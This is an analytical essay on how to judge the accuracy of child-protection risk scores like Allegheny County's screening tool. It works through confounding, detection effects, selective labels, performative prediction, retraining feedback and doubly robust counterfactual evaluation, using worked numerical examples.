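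Researchers call these worst-case bounds and usually credit them to the economist Charles Manski. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) derives them by assuming only that the probability of each unseen outcome is between 0 and 1. The width of each range is the share of children who got a response, so the more closely an agency follows a score, the less anyone can learn from its records about whether the score was right. Allegheny County investigated 82% of referrals in its top risk group once the tool was in use, which would leave a range 82 percentage points wide.

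The extremes of the range are implausible. A risk of 71.8% would mean that every investigated child would have gone to hospital without the investigation. But the data alone can't rule this out, so a researcher who wants a narrower range has to state further assumptions. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) suggests limiting how far the unseen outcomes can differ from the seen ones among similar cases, then checking how much the limit can be loosened before the conclusion fails.

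The same approach works for the example above. Assume that, without a response, investigated children would have had the same injury rate as uninvestigated children with the same score, or a rate higher by no more than a fixed margin. The risk without a response is then at least 6% for high scorers and at most 4% plus 0.3 times the margin for low scorers. High scorers must therefore be in more danger if the margin is less than about 6.7 points. A margin of that size would mean that the low scorers the agency investigated would have had an injury rate of about 10.7% without a response, compared with 4% for the low scorers it left alone.

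The Colorado model doesn't use the current allegation, so a child from a family with no history may get a low score even when the caller describes clear sexual abuse. Grimon and Mills note that state law requires an investigation in such a case. Low-scoring children whom an agency investigates may therefore be in much more danger than those it screens out. The Allegheny tool does use the allegation, which should make the difference smaller there, although screeners still hear details that the model doesn't have.

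The screened-out children aren't a perfect guide to Y(0) either, because a few of their families get a visit or voluntary services. The bounds also depend on the hospital having recorded injuries to the children the agency left alone.

### Four problems that people call confounding

People use "confounding" for at least four different problems with these tests. It helps to separate them because fixing one can make another worse.

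Sometimes the response and the later harm have a common cause. A frightening allegation makes an investigation more likely and is also a sign that the child may get hurt. Investigated children can then have more injuries than other children even if investigations protect them. van Geloven and colleagues give an example from a New Zealand model of heart disease. The model predicts an 11% risk over five years for one woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication, and 8% for the same woman without the medication. The medication itself is very unlikely to raise the risk. Doctors prescribe it to people with a history of high blood pressure, which raises the risk and which the model left out.

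A common cause of this kind biases any comparison of investigated children with uninvestigated ones, so a researcher can't simply use the uninvestigated children to fill in the missing values of Y(0). But it doesn't necessarily bias the comparison of high-scoring children with low-scoring ones. If investigations changed neither harm nor records, as in case D, the hospital figures would show the true risk however staff chose which families to investigate.

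In case A, a long family history raises a child's score and also prompts caseworkers to act, and their response prevents the injury that the score predicted. This can happen even if no one sees the score, because caseworkers can read the history themselves.

Controlling for the response by comparing high and low scorers only among investigated children can easily make the problem worse. The low scorers who are investigated are those whose referral alarmed somebody, so they are in more danger than low scorers generally, and the score will tend to look weaker than it is. Epidemiologists ran into a related problem during the pandemic, when a model fitted to the records of more than 17 million British adults appeared to show that smoking protected people from dying of covid. French policymakers nearly left smokers out of the groups they advised to shield. Van Geloven and colleagues think the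 likely reason for the result is that the model also adjusted for conditions that smoking causes, such as lung disease.

A selection problem arises when the outcome can be seen only for some people. A bank, for example, learns whether an applicant will default only if it makes the loan, and Rambachan and colleagues list child protection among the fields with a similar gap. Removal from home has this problem because it comes after an investigation. For that reason, Coston and colleagues predicted repeat referrals instead of removals in their test on Allegheny's data. Hospital visits are a better choice because a child can go to hospital with a broken arm whether or not the agency has contacted the family.

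But selection can return if the records cover only one place. Grimon and Mills matched hospital visits across Colorado, and 14% of them took place outside the county they were studying. A foster placement can also move a child to another area. Records from a single local hospital may therefore miss some of the children who got the strongest response, most of whom will have had high scores. That would make the score look less accurate than it is.

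The remaining problem, the detection effect, is probably the most serious threat to a positive result, because it can make a worthless score look valid.

### How much does contact with the agency add to hospital records?

Some of the additional medical contact is compulsory. At least until recently, Ohio required every child entering foster care or changing placement to have a medical evaluation within five working days. *Mandates are not enough* (Beal, Carle and colleagues, 2026) reports that 73% of the required visits were completed in one Ohio county, which pays Cincinnati Children's Hospital to do these evaluations. The same hospital runs the region's only paediatric emergency department, so a researcher who counted every visit to the hospital as a sign of harm would include many of these required evaluations.

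The Pittsburgh study counted only emergency and inpatient visits, which should exclude most routine check-ups. The count could still include visits that result from a check-up, for example when a doctor finds a half-healed fracture and sends the child for treatment. It could also include cases in which a doctor who knows about an investigation is quicker to record a bruise as abuse.

Grimon and Mills tried to reduce the detection effect by ignoring hospital visits in the first 30 days, when an investigator may have arranged care for untreated conditions. Their results were much the same when they ignored 60 days, or none. This is reassuring about their trial, but it is weak evidence about comparisons between high and low scorers. The agency investigated about the same share of families in both arms of the trial, so any extra visits would mostly cancel out, but they don't when it investigates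 one group far more often than the other. A waiting period also doesn't remove the effect of closer attention that continues for months.

Contact may reduce medical visits too. *Child Welfare Involvement and Health Outcomes in Infants With Prenatal Substance Exposure*, a 2026 study of Pennsylvania infants on Medicaid, compared siblings who differed in whether the child welfare system was involved with them at birth. Involvement was associated with 20% fewer of the more serious emergency visits, but also with 15% fewer on-time check-ups. The families may have had fewer emergencies, or some parents may have become wary of doctors who might report them again. In the second case, the detection effect is negative, and the records make the children look safer than they are.

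*Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being* (Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey, 2025), an American study, found the opposite pattern for routine care. It compared children on either side of the threshold at which an agency investigates by default. Those just above it had fewer recorded injuries and more preventative care over the next two months. More contact with doctors should, if anything, have led to more recorded injuries, so the investigations probably prevented more injuries than the extra contact brought to light, at least for children near the threshold.

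Researchers have also long disagreed about whether families who get services attract more reports only because more professionals are watching them. Drake, Jonson-Reid and Kim (2017), in *Surveillance Bias in Child Maltreatment*, studied US reports on 825,763 children and concluded that the effect is real but very small. They estimated that it raised repeat reports among families who got services by about 4.5% after three months and 1.8% after three years. *Lifetime rates and types of subsequent child protection system contact* offers a different argument against a strong surveillance effect. Among re-referred children with a known reporter each time, 94% had at least one later report from a different kind of source, such as a teacher after a doctor.

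Both findings make it harder to dismiss repeat reports as the product of surveillance. They are less helpful for hospital visits, because Drake and colleagues counted additional reports from mental health and social service staff, and a caseworker who asks for an X-ray adds a hospital visit without making a new report. The effect on reports may also be the net result of two opposing tendencies. *The Effect of VoorZorg, the Dutch Nurse-Family Partnership, on Child Maltreatment*, a trial of nurse visits to young mothers, notes that staff who visit a home regularly see more but may report less, because they are already dealing with the problem or don't want to lose the mother's trust.

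### Which assumptions would rescue the simple comparison?

To conclude from the recorded gap that high scorers are at greater risk than low scorers, a researcher needs to assume that the agency's involvement reduces recorded injuries per 1,000 children at least as much among high scorers as among low scorers. If so, the equation for the observed rate implies that the true gap in risk is at least as large as the recorded one.

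Assuming that a response never raises recorded harm does not establish that a score is valid when low scorers also get responses. It would in the four cases, because it rules out case C, so any score that produced 15% and 5% would have to be valid. But the agency described earlier investigates 30% of low scorers as well as 70% of high scorers. Suppose that injury visits follow for 8% of the investigated high scorers and 4% of the investigated low scorers. The overall rates are then 7.4% and 4%, so the score looks valid. Suppose also that the investigations did nothing for the high scorers, while the investigated low scorers would have had an injury rate of 24% without them. The risk without a response is then 7.4% for high scorers and 10% for low scorers, so the score ranks the two groups backwards even though no investigation added a visit.

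That example is contrived, and the fuller assumption seems fairly plausible if the effect of detection is small. High scorers get more investigations and services, and they probably have more injuries to prevent. The main doubt is whether families with long histories of trouble are the hardest to help. An agency might achieve much more with a low-scoring family in a sudden crisis, for instance by getting a violent partner out of the house.

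If responses made no difference to any child, the hospital's figures would be the risk without a response. But that assumption is hard to reconcile with the results of Rittenhouse and her co-authors, and anyone who recommends the score as a way to protect children can't consistently make it. It is also unsafe to assume that the agency's influence is the same at every score and cancels out, since Allegheny County investigated high scorers more often even before it had a tool. Researchers could instead estimate the missing outcomes from similar children whom the agency screened out, but this works only if the files contain everything that influenced both the staff's decision and the child's risk.

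None of these assumptions makes a negative result informative. If responses prevent injuries, we would expect no gap between high and low scorers from a worthless score, and also from a good score used by an effective agency.

Detection is the main worry for the Pittsburgh results, which showed a threefold gap in all injuries and a tenfold gap in abuse injuries. Before the tool, screeners investigated about half of the highest-risk referrals and about a third of the lowest-risk ones. If every investigation added the same number of visits, a rough calculation suggests that detection alone could give high scorers at most about one and a half times as many visits as low scorers. It is hard to believe that detection produced the whole threefold gap, because investigations would have to add about 19 emergency or inpatient injury visits for every 100 high-scoring children investigated, and none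 for low scorers.

Investigations alone could more easily account for the gap in abuse injuries. High scorers had only 1.8 more abuse injuries per 100 children than low scorers, so investigations would have to add fewer than four abuse diagnoses for every 100 high scorers investigated. Investigators could well have that effect by asking doctors to examine children they suspect have been abused. Many children have several referrals, which makes an investigation at some point more likely and reduces the number of extra visits needed in both calculations. Even so, the threefold gap in injuries of all kinds is probably better evidence for the score than the tenfold gap in abuse injuries.

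## Does it matter whether staff were seeing the scores when the data were recorded?

The best defence of the Pittsburgh hospital results is that the data were recorded before staff saw any scores. Screeners in Allegheny County first saw a score in August 2016. The referrals in the 2020 hospital study end in May 2016, the hospital records end in 2015, and the researchers calculated every score afterwards. So a top-band score could not have led a screener to send out an investigator or a doctor to examine a bruise more closely. Vaithianathan and colleagues, who developed version 2, also used only records from before the launch, following the children until 31 July 2016.

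A score calculated in this way is retrospective, whereas a live score is one that staff saw when they made their decision. Retrospective scores have no display effect because they didn't exist when staff made their decisions, so the county can't have made its own forecasts come true by acting on them. The response effect and the detection effect remain, because the county was investigating families, opening cases and removing children long before it had a model, and it did so more often in the families that the model would later score high.

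### What staff could see without a score

The score summarises files that screeners could already open. Version 2 counts a family's earlier referrals and confirmed allegations, the cases the county opened for them over the previous 180, 365 and 548 days, and the child's placements in care over the same periods. One variable records whether the child was already in a placement when the referral came in. A screener who found two recent placements in the file could have become worried without seeing the score.

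Many of these variables describe what the county did earlier, so a high score partly measures past response. A boy with an open case may have a caseworker visiting every month, whatever a screener decides about the latest call. The visits may keep him safer, lead to more trips to the doctor, or both. Children with high scores therefore get more of a response than the screening decisions alone account for.

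On the other hand, the score used to be only fairly loosely related to those decisions. Vaithianathan and colleagues say that screeners, who had a lot of history to read and little time, often relied heavily on the allegation, which version 1 of the tool ignored and version 2 takes into account. After the tool and its protocols were in place, the gap in investigation rates between the top and bottom risk groups grew from 20 percentage points (51% against 31%) to 63 (82% against 19%).

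The size of that gap determines how much the response can distort a test. The table shows two extreme cases for both periods. In the first, high scorers really have three times the risk of low scorers, and an investigation halves a child's risk. In the second, both groups have five injuries per 100 children, and an investigation prevents no injuries but adds two recorded visits per 100 children investigated.

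| Period | Recorded ratio if the true ratio is 3 and investigations protect | Recorded ratio if the true ratio is 1 and investigations only add visits |
|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 2.6 | 1.07 |
| With the tool | 2.0 | 1.23 |

Protection makes the score look worse than it is and detection makes it look better. Both distortions are smaller in the older records, though still present. The arithmetic is rough because it treats an investigation as the whole response and assumes that children with the same score were in equal danger whether or not the county investigated them. Still, it suggests that a threefold gap in older records deserves more trust than the same gap in records from a county that was using the score.

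### Children whose outcome means something different

In old records, removal also means something different after a screen-out, which affects how developers build a model as well as how they test it. If the county investigated a girl's case and she was still at home two years later, somebody had looked at her family and left her there. If the county screened her out, perhaps nobody ever looked. A court could have removed her only if someone called again and the county investigated that later call. This is probably why Vaithianathan and colleagues built and tested version 2 using only the 45,801 of their 82,211 records in which the county had investigated, though they don't explain the choice.

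Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, where the "label" is the outcome a model is meant to predict. Excluding the screened-out children gives the label a consistent meaning, but the model is then fitted only to children whom screeners picked.

Suppose 1,000 referrals have identical files, but in 200 of them the caller describes something alarming that the model has no variable for. Screeners investigate all 200, along with 100 of the other 800. After an investigation, courts remove 30% of the children in the alarming cases and 5% of the others. That makes 65 removals among the 300 investigated children, so the model's estimate for this type of file is about 22%. If the county had investigated all 1,000, courts would have removed 100 children, or 10%. The model's estimate is therefore more than double the correct figure for the next family with such a file, unless that caller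 also describes something alarming.

An error of this kind can distort the ranking only if its size varies between types of file, which it probably does. Screeners are likely to investigate families with no history only if the call is worrying, and to be less selective about families with a long history. In that case the model overstates risk the most for low scorers, and so understates the difference between them and high scorers. Other patterns of selection would have the opposite effect.

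The accuracy figures have the same limit, because the developers fitted the model to 32,224 of those 45,801 investigated records and tested it on the other 13,577. Among referrals in the test group with a child who scored 20, about 55% led to a removal within two years. A screener can't learn from that figure how many screened-out children with the same score would have been removed if someone had visited them.

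One point in favour of the hospital checks is that the odds ratios for injury cover all 82,211 records, including those of children the county screened out. The model is intended to help decide whom to investigate, so evidence about screened-out children is badly needed, and the removal figures don't provide it.

Los Angeles County avoids most of the difficulty by using its model later in the process. *Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model* (2022), by Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues, describes a model fitted to investigated referrals from 2016 and 2017 to predict removal within 24 months. The county began using it in August 2021 to alert supervisors to the riskiest tenth of new investigations. All the children it scores for this purpose are under investigation, as were all the children in the training data. In the test data, 56.9% of the children the model would have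 flagged later entered foster care, compared with 8% of the others, and the AUC was 83%. These scores were also calculated retrospectively. Once supervisors get the alerts, they may direct extra help to the flagged families, which may prevent some of the predicted removals.

### One score, two opposite verdicts

Once staff can see a score, it can look better or worse than it did on old records, depending on which outcome the researcher checks. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 high scorers and 1,000 low scorers, 12% of the high scorers and 4% of the low scorers would be injured without an investigation. An investigation halves each child's risk. Courts remove 20% of investigated high scorers and 5% of investigated low scorers. Staff investigate 50% of high scorers and 30% of low scorers before they can see the score, and 80% and 20% afterwards.

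| | Before staff see the score | After staff see the score |
|---|---|---|
| Removals (high scorers, low scorers) | 100, 15 | 160, 10 |
| AUC for removal | 70% | 74% |
| Injuries (high scorers, low scorers) | 90, 34 | 72, 36 |
| AUC for injury | 62% | 59% |

The children and their scores are the same in both columns, so the score ranks them by the risk they would face without a response exactly as well as it did before. But a researcher who checks removals would conclude that the score has improved, because the flag leads to more investigations of high scorers and investigations lead to removals. One who checks injuries would conclude that it has deteriorated, because the extra investigations protected some of the high scorers.

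The example slightly overstates removals, since the 300 extra high scorers whom staff investigate would probably be less worrying than the 500 they already chose. But even if courts removed those 300 at half the rate, removals among high scorers would rise from 100 to 130.

A forecast is self-fulfilling if acting on it makes the predicted outcome more likely, and self-defeating if acting on it makes the outcome less likely. The score in the example is self-fulfilling for removal and self-defeating for injury. If investigators send more children to the doctor, more injuries could be detected, which could make the score self-fulfilling for recorded injuries even as actual injuries fall.

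In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction "performative" if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. One of their examples is a bank that charges a borrower a higher interest rate because it expects him to default, which makes default more likely. Because outcomes can depend on the model in use, they measure each model's error on the outcomes that would follow if people acted on its predictions, instead of on past outcomes.

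Low error in this sense does not guarantee a good result for the people concerned. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. With suitable numbers, a model that predicts a 75% chance of heads would be exactly right, because announcing 75% makes the chance 75%. But the model with the smallest average squared error would predict 83%, although the chance would then be only about 77%. The exaggerated forecast has lower error because it pushes the outcome closer to certainty, which makes it easier to predict. A child protection agency has no reason to want children's outcomes to become more predictable in this way.

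### What a change in accuracy means

Medicine has more experience of models that change what they predict. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh describe the problem in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* (2019). If a model identifies patients in danger and doctors save them, the features that used to predict a bad outcome no longer do, and the model appears to get worse. The better the model and the treatment, the faster this happens. The argument depends on doctors acting on the forecast, the treatment working, and the researcher measuring the outcome that the treatment prevents. In child protection, it applies to injuries if investigations or services prevent them, but not to removals, because investigations make those more common.

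In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) worked out when falling accuracy can be treated as a sign of success. They consider a treatment that a patient either gets or doesn't, an outcome that either happens or doesn't, and a single patient feature with two values. Before the model is introduced, doctors treat either everybody or nobody. Afterwards, they treat only patients whose predicted chance of the outcome is above a threshold. The mix of patients stays the same.

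Under those conditions, if the predicted outcome is a bad one and doctors used to treat nobody, a fall in the AUC means that the model helped patients. Doctors now treat the high-risk group, the treatment works, and those patients' outcomes become more like those of the low-risk group. A rise in the AUC means that the treatment hurt them. If doctors used to treat everybody, a fall means that the model did harm and a rise means that it helped. The only change in that case is that low-risk patients lose their treatment. If it was helping them, their outcomes get worse, the two groups become more alike and the AUC falls.

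Van Amsterdam and colleagues are mainly concerned about models that stay accurate while their use does harm. In their hypothetical example, a hospital wants to spare dying cancer patients unnecessary radiotherapy, so it builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a patient's tumour is growing. It then gives radiotherapy only to patients with slower-growing tumours, who have the better outlook. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation. The patients whom radiotherapy would have helped don't get it and die sooner, which widens the survival gap between the two groups and makes the model look at least as accurate as before. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that harmful models could gain more than ten percentage points of AUC after deployment, even when the treatment's effect didn't differ greatly between patients.

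The same thing could happen in child protection if investigations made things worse, at least for some families. In the example of 2,000 children, an investigation might instead raise each child's risk of injury by half, perhaps because frightened parents stop taking their children to the doctor. High scorers would then have 3.3 times as many injuries as low scorers before staff saw the score and 3.8 times as many afterwards. Greater harm from investigations would therefore make the score look better at predicting injuries.

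Real agencies don't meet the conditions under which the AUC shows whether a score did good or harm. Allegheny's screeners had been investigating about half of one group and a third of another, rather than everyone or no one, and van Amsterdam and colleagues leave such mixed policies to future work. When staff in the example above begin to see the score, injuries among high scorers fall from 90 to 72 and injuries among low scorers rise from 34 to 36. Both changes reduce the AUC, although the first is a benefit and the second is a harm. Injuries fall by 16 overall, but nobody could work that out from the AUC.

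The same paper has a result about calibration. A model is calibrated if its predicted percentages match what happens, so that, for example, 10% of the people it puts at 10% have the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model was calibrated on the old data and is still calibrated after deployment, either nobody's treatment changed or it changed only for people to whom it made no difference. So a model that remains perfectly calibrated has not improved the outcome it predicts. The proof again assumes a single two-valued feature, a uniform policy before deployment and correctly recorded outcomes. In hospital data, an increase in recording could also offset a drop in real injuries, and the model would seem calibrated even though the agency had made children safer.

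### A checklist that staff were already using

Child welfare workers fill in the California Family Risk Assessment, a statewide checklist, by hand at the end of an investigation to estimate the chance of further maltreatment within two years. Because the score was already in use, the checklist's developers could not test it on children whom it had never affected. Johnson (2004), in *Effectiveness of California's Child Welfare Structured Decision-Making (SDM) Model*, followed 7,685 families whom workers had assessed this way. Families with higher scores went on to have more maltreatment, and the pattern held across racial and ethnic groups and in counties of different sizes.

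Johnson says this finding holds only "in the absence of receipt of effective services". The condition makes sense because workers knew the scores, and a family that scored high might well get help as a result. If the help worked, the family would have less maltreatment than its score predicted, and a good checklist would seem less accurate than it was.

But it is hard to apply such a condition without creating a new bias. If researchers leave out every family that got services, for example, the remaining high scorers are mostly families whom a worker judged able to cope despite the score. These families are probably safer than high scorers in general, so the checklist looks less predictive than it is.

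Leaving out only the families whom services helped is more dangerous, because it can make a worthless checklist look valid. Suppose that 20% of families have further maltreatment whatever their score, and that 100 high-scoring families get services that do nothing. Twenty of them have further maltreatment and 80 don't. A researcher who credits the services with half of those 80 good outcomes, and drops those 40 families, is left with 20 cases of maltreatment among 60 families, a rate of 33%, compared with 20% among low scorers. The researcher has created the whole difference by deciding which services were effective after seeing the outcomes. To avoid this, researchers have to define effective services by something other than the family's own outcome, such as the type of programme or the number of sessions attended.

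When staff can see a score and it predicts well, leaving everyone in the analysis may be the better choice. If services reduce maltreatment and high scorers get more of them, an upward trend across the scores would have been steeper without the services. The main worry is then that staff who visit a family also notice and report more, though Drake and his co-authors found that this adds only a few per cent to repeat reports. Checklists have a further problem that hotline models don't, because workers fill them in themselves after weeks of contact with the family. A worker who already thinks a family needs help can settle doubtful answers in favour of a higher score, and the worker's judgement then makes the checklist look more accurate.

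### Retraining on data that the scores shaped

Agencies rebuild models as they go out of date. Version 2 of the Allegheny tool lost the public benefit records and most of the mental health and addiction variables used in version 1, because the county's data systems had changed. Its developers could still use records from before the launch, but those records get older every year, so they can't be used indefinitely. The weights that the county re-estimated in July 2019 would already reflect the influence of earlier scores if they were based on referrals from after August 2016.

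A score can also affect a child's later scores, even if the model is not retrained. If a high score in 2017 led a screener to investigate a family and the county then opened a case, the open case could raise the child's score at the next referral in 2018.

Retraining a model can add to the problem. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model, trained on patients from 2015 to 2020, that gives a 9% chance of survival to a patient with severe lung failure after a stem cell transplant. The hospital doesn't offer a heart-lung machine to anyone whose predicted chance is below 10%, so the patient goes without it and dies. The developers then retrain the model on newer records, in which even fewer transplant patients survived, and the new version predicts even lower chances of survival for such patients.

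Removals could follow the same path, because high scores lead to more investigations and so to more removals, and a model retrained on those removals gives similar families even higher scores. The feedback runs the other way for injuries. If a high score brings protection, the newer records show fewer injuries in high-scoring families, the retrained model lowers their scores, and the agency responds less until injuries rise again.

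Perdomo and colleagues found conditions under which repeated retraining settles down. The measure of error must be smooth and strongly convex, roughly meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point and no flat stretches. Small changes in the model must also cause only small changes in the data, and how small depends on the shape of the bowl. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. In their extreme example, the outcome never happens if the model predicts a risk of at least 50%, and always happens if it predicts less. This would be true of an agency that could prevent all harm but acted only at or above that threshold. When the model predicted certain harm, the agency would prevent it, so the retrained model would predict no harm. The agency would then do nothing, every child would get hurt, and the next version would predict certain harm again. *Performative Prediction: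 Past and Future* (2023), a survey of later work, covers extensions to several competing models and to people who lose trust in inaccurate predictions, but these results also require limits on how much the data change in response to the models.

When retraining does settle, the final model is accurate about a world in which people act on its predictions. A simple version of the mathematics in Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows what that means for a score. Let s be the injury rate for a type of child when no model is in use, f the model's current prediction, and b the strength of the feedback. The next version of the model then predicts:

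next prediction = s + b × f

Suppose s is 20% and b is −0.5, so that every two percentage points of predicted risk prompt enough extra protection to prevent one percentage point of injury. The first model, built on old records, predicts 20%. When the agency uses that model, the injury rate falls to 10%, so the second model predicts 10%. The agency then provides less extra protection, and the injury rate rises to 15%. Later models predict 15%, 12.5% and 13.75%, and the predictions eventually settle at 13.3%, which is s divided by 1 − b. For removals, b is positive. If s is still 20% and b is 0.5, the predictions rise from 20% to 30% and then 35%, and eventually settle at 40%.

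If b were the same for every child, these errors would matter less, because dividing every prediction by the same number leaves the ranking unchanged, and the county uses the ranking. Hardt proves that retraining can preserve the ranking even when the feedback is very strong, provided that some part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model and the developers add a large enough penalty on big predictions. But an agency is unlikely to help all families equally. For example, one group of children might have a 20% injury rate and a b of −0.9, because the agency protects them very well once it is alerted, while another has a 12% rate and a b of 0, because the agency cannot help them at all. Retraining settles at predictions of 10.5% for the first group and 12% for the second, so the model ranks the children who most need the agency below those it cannot help.

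Hardt also shows that one can undo the feedback if it is constant. In the first example, the predictions went from 20% to 10% to 15%, changes of −10 and +5 points. Dividing the second change by the first gives b, which is −0.5, and b can then be used to recover the original 20%. This requires three successive models while nothing else changes, but Allegheny County has changed its protocols, its variables and several of its policies since 2016. Even if the calculation worked, it would remove only the display effect. The 20% is the injury rate with staff working as they did before they had a score, so it already leaves out the injuries those staff prevented.

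## Can case records show what would have happened without a response?

Hotline records include many children whom the agency left alone. Coston and colleagues use these records to estimate how a score would perform if the agency investigated nobody, which they call counterfactual evaluation. They fill in the missing outcomes of investigated children from similar children whom staff screened out. This removes from the estimate both the protection that investigations give and the extra hospital visits they cause. The method is difficult because screeners don't choose at random whom to leave alone.

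### Reweighting the children nobody investigated

Suppose 200 children have high scores. Callers described something mild in 100 cases and something severe in the other 100. Staff investigate 20 of the mild cases and 80 of the severe ones. Some of the children whose cases they don't investigate are later injured.

| Allegation | Children | Not investigated | Injuries among those not investigated | Weight per child | Injuries after weighting |
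|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 100 | 80 | 8 | 1.25 | 10 |
| Severe | 100 | 20 | 8 | 5 | 40 |

Of the 100 uninvestigated children, 16 were injured, a raw rate of 16%. But 80 of the 100 had mild allegations, compared with half of all the high scorers. Inverse weighting corrects for this difference by counting each child 1/p times, where p is the child's chance of being left uninvestigated. A child with a severe allegation had a 20% chance, so she counts five times, once for herself and four times for investigated children like her. The weighted total is 50 injuries among 200 children, or 25%.

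If the county never recorded how severe the allegations were, the analyst would see 200 similar children, half of them investigated, and give each of the other 100 a weight of 2. The weighted estimate would be 32 injuries among 200 children, or 16% again, and the analyst could not detect the mistake from the data.

### What the method assumes about a hotline

The 25% is correct only if the records contain everything that influences both the decision to investigate and the child's risk without an investigation. Coston and colleagues call this assumption exchangeability. They concede that nobody can test it, but think it may be reasonable in Allegheny County because the data cover most of what screeners use. The data include more than 1,000 variables for each call, among them the type of allegation and the screener's own ratings of risk and danger.

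The ratings help because they capture some of the screener's impression of the call, but a category and a rating still leave out a lot. Two callers might both report a lack of supervision, one about a ten-year-old alone for an hour after school and the other about a toddler found near a main road at night. If both cases get the same codes, they look identical in the data, although the toddler is in more danger and staff are more likely to investigate that report. Staff usually pick out the more alarming cases, so the children they leave alone are probably safer than their files suggest, and the estimated risk without a response will be too low.

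The method also needs overlap, which means that every kind of child must have some chance of not being investigated. If that chance is 2% for one kind of child, each uninvestigated child of that kind counts as 50 children. If it is zero, there are no uninvestigated children of that kind to reweight. We therefore cannot use referrals that the law requires an agency to investigate to estimate risk without a response. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that it is hard even to think about what would have happened under a decision that was never possible.

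Coston and colleagues suggest dropping cases in which the decision was nearly certain, because staff don't need a score to decide them. This is sensible when the certainty comes from the law or from obvious facts, but not when it comes from the score. With Allegheny County's default in place, staff investigated 82% of the highest-risk referrals, so each uninvestigated child in the group would have to represent between five and six children on average, instead of about two before the tool. For some types of referral, the chance of a screen-out is probably close to zero, and dropping them would exclude the children whose treatment depends most on the score.

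The default also makes exchangeability less plausible. Supervisors have to justify each exception in writing, so the exceptions probably depend on details missing from the data. For example, the report may have been a duplicate, or the child may have already moved in with her grandmother. Such children are safer than others with similar records, and the method would count each of them five times or more.

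Medicine has the same problem. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, point out that hospitals often offer extra help to every patient who scores above a fixed threshold on a readmission risk index. Inverse weighting can't be used there because it needs some randomness in who gets the help. *A Gaussian process framework for overlap and causal effect estimation* (2018) warned that clinical decision support and fixed treatment rules could destroy overlap.

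The remaining assumption, consistency, is that "no response" has a definite meaning and that an uninvestigated child's recorded outcome is the outcome under no response. Coston and colleagues mainly discuss whether investigating one family could change what happens to another. They think this is unlikely, and they give all the children in a family the same decision. It could still happen if investigators are overloaded. The meaning of "no response" is probably a bigger problem, because some screened-out families still get services or already have an open case. Strictly, then, the method estimates the risk without a new investigation.

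Later decisions can also affect the outcome of a screened-out referral. If staff screen out a referral in March and investigate another about the same child in May, the investigation may prevent an injury in June, and the March referral will appear to have had a good outcome without a response. *Prediction under interventions* addresses this problem in medicine by defining risk under a treatment strategy that continues throughout the follow-up. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) distinguishes a patient's risk if untreated from the risk under a strategy of "do nothing", and has to estimate the missing outcomes differently for each. Later decisions would affect a two-year study of injuries, but Coston and colleagues largely avoid the problem because their outcome is a repeat referral within six months, and the new call comes before any new investigation.

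### Why use two models?

Inverse weighting depends on a model of whom staff investigate. An analyst could instead build a model of injuries among the uninvestigated children, use it to predict every child's risk, and average the predictions. Doubly robust estimation combines the two approaches. It gives each child an adjusted outcome:

adjusted outcome = m(X) + [(1 − T) / (1 − π(X))] × (Y − m(X))

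X is the recorded information, m(X) is the predicted risk without an investigation, and π(X) is the predicted chance of an investigation. T is 1 if staff investigated and 0 if they didn't, and Y is the recorded outcome. For an investigated child, the formula gives just the prediction, because the second term is zero. For an uninvestigated child, it adds the prediction's error multiplied by the child's weight. The average over all the children estimates their risk without a response.

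The result can still be correct if one of the two models is wrong. In the example, suppose the injury model predicts a 20% risk for children with severe allegations instead of the correct 40%. Its predictions then add up to 30 injuries instead of 50. But among the 20 uninvestigated children with severe allegations, the model predicts four injuries, and eight occurred. Multiplying the four extra injuries by the weight of 5 adds the missing 20.

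Suppose instead that the injury model is right, but the analyst wrongly believes that staff investigated half of each group and so gives everyone a weight of 2. The prediction errors now add up to zero in each group, so doubling them still gives zero, and the estimate is still 25%.

If both models are wrong in these ways, the total is 30 + 2 × 4, or 38 injuries, and the estimate is 19%. The remaining error is the product of the two models' errors, so the estimate can be accurate even when each model is only fairly good. For severe allegations, the injury model is 20 points too low and the weight is 60% too small, so the estimate is 12 points too low, or 6 points across all 200 children. Multiplying the errors doesn't help if the county never recorded severity, because both models then leave it out and the estimate is 16%.

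The adjusted outcomes also give the usual measures of accuracy. Suppose another 800 children have low scores, staff investigate none of them, and 50 are injured.

- Precision is the share of high scorers who would have an injury without a response. It is the average adjusted outcome among high scorers, which is 25%.
- Recall is the share of all the children who would have an injury whom the score ranks as high. It is the high scorers' total divided by everyone's total, or 50 out of 100. Using only the uninvestigated children, an analyst would get 16 out of 66, or 24%.
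- Calibration compares the average adjusted outcome in each band with what the model predicted for that band. A model that predicted 25% for the high scorers would be correct, but against the raw rate of 16% it would seem to exaggerate.

The adjusted outcomes are meaningful only when averaged. An uninvestigated child with a severe allegation has an adjusted outcome of 3.4 if she has an injury and −1.6 if she doesn't, and neither can be a probability. Large weights also make the averages imprecise. In the example, eight children account for 40 of the 50 weighted injuries, so the 95% interval around the 25% estimate is roughly 14% to 36%.

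### Results from Allegheny County

In the simulation by Coston and colleagues in which recorded outcomes favoured the worse of two models, the doubly robust evaluation came closest to the truth. Evaluating the models only on untreated cases was also misleading, because it hid how badly the ordinary model, which predicts recorded outcomes, did on treated cases. Adding treatment to the ordinary model as a variable didn't solve the problem. When treatment halved the risk instead of cutting it by 90%, the two models were much closer in how well they ranked cases. The simulation was designed to meet all three assumptions, so it is evidence that the method works when they hold, but not that they hold at a hotline.

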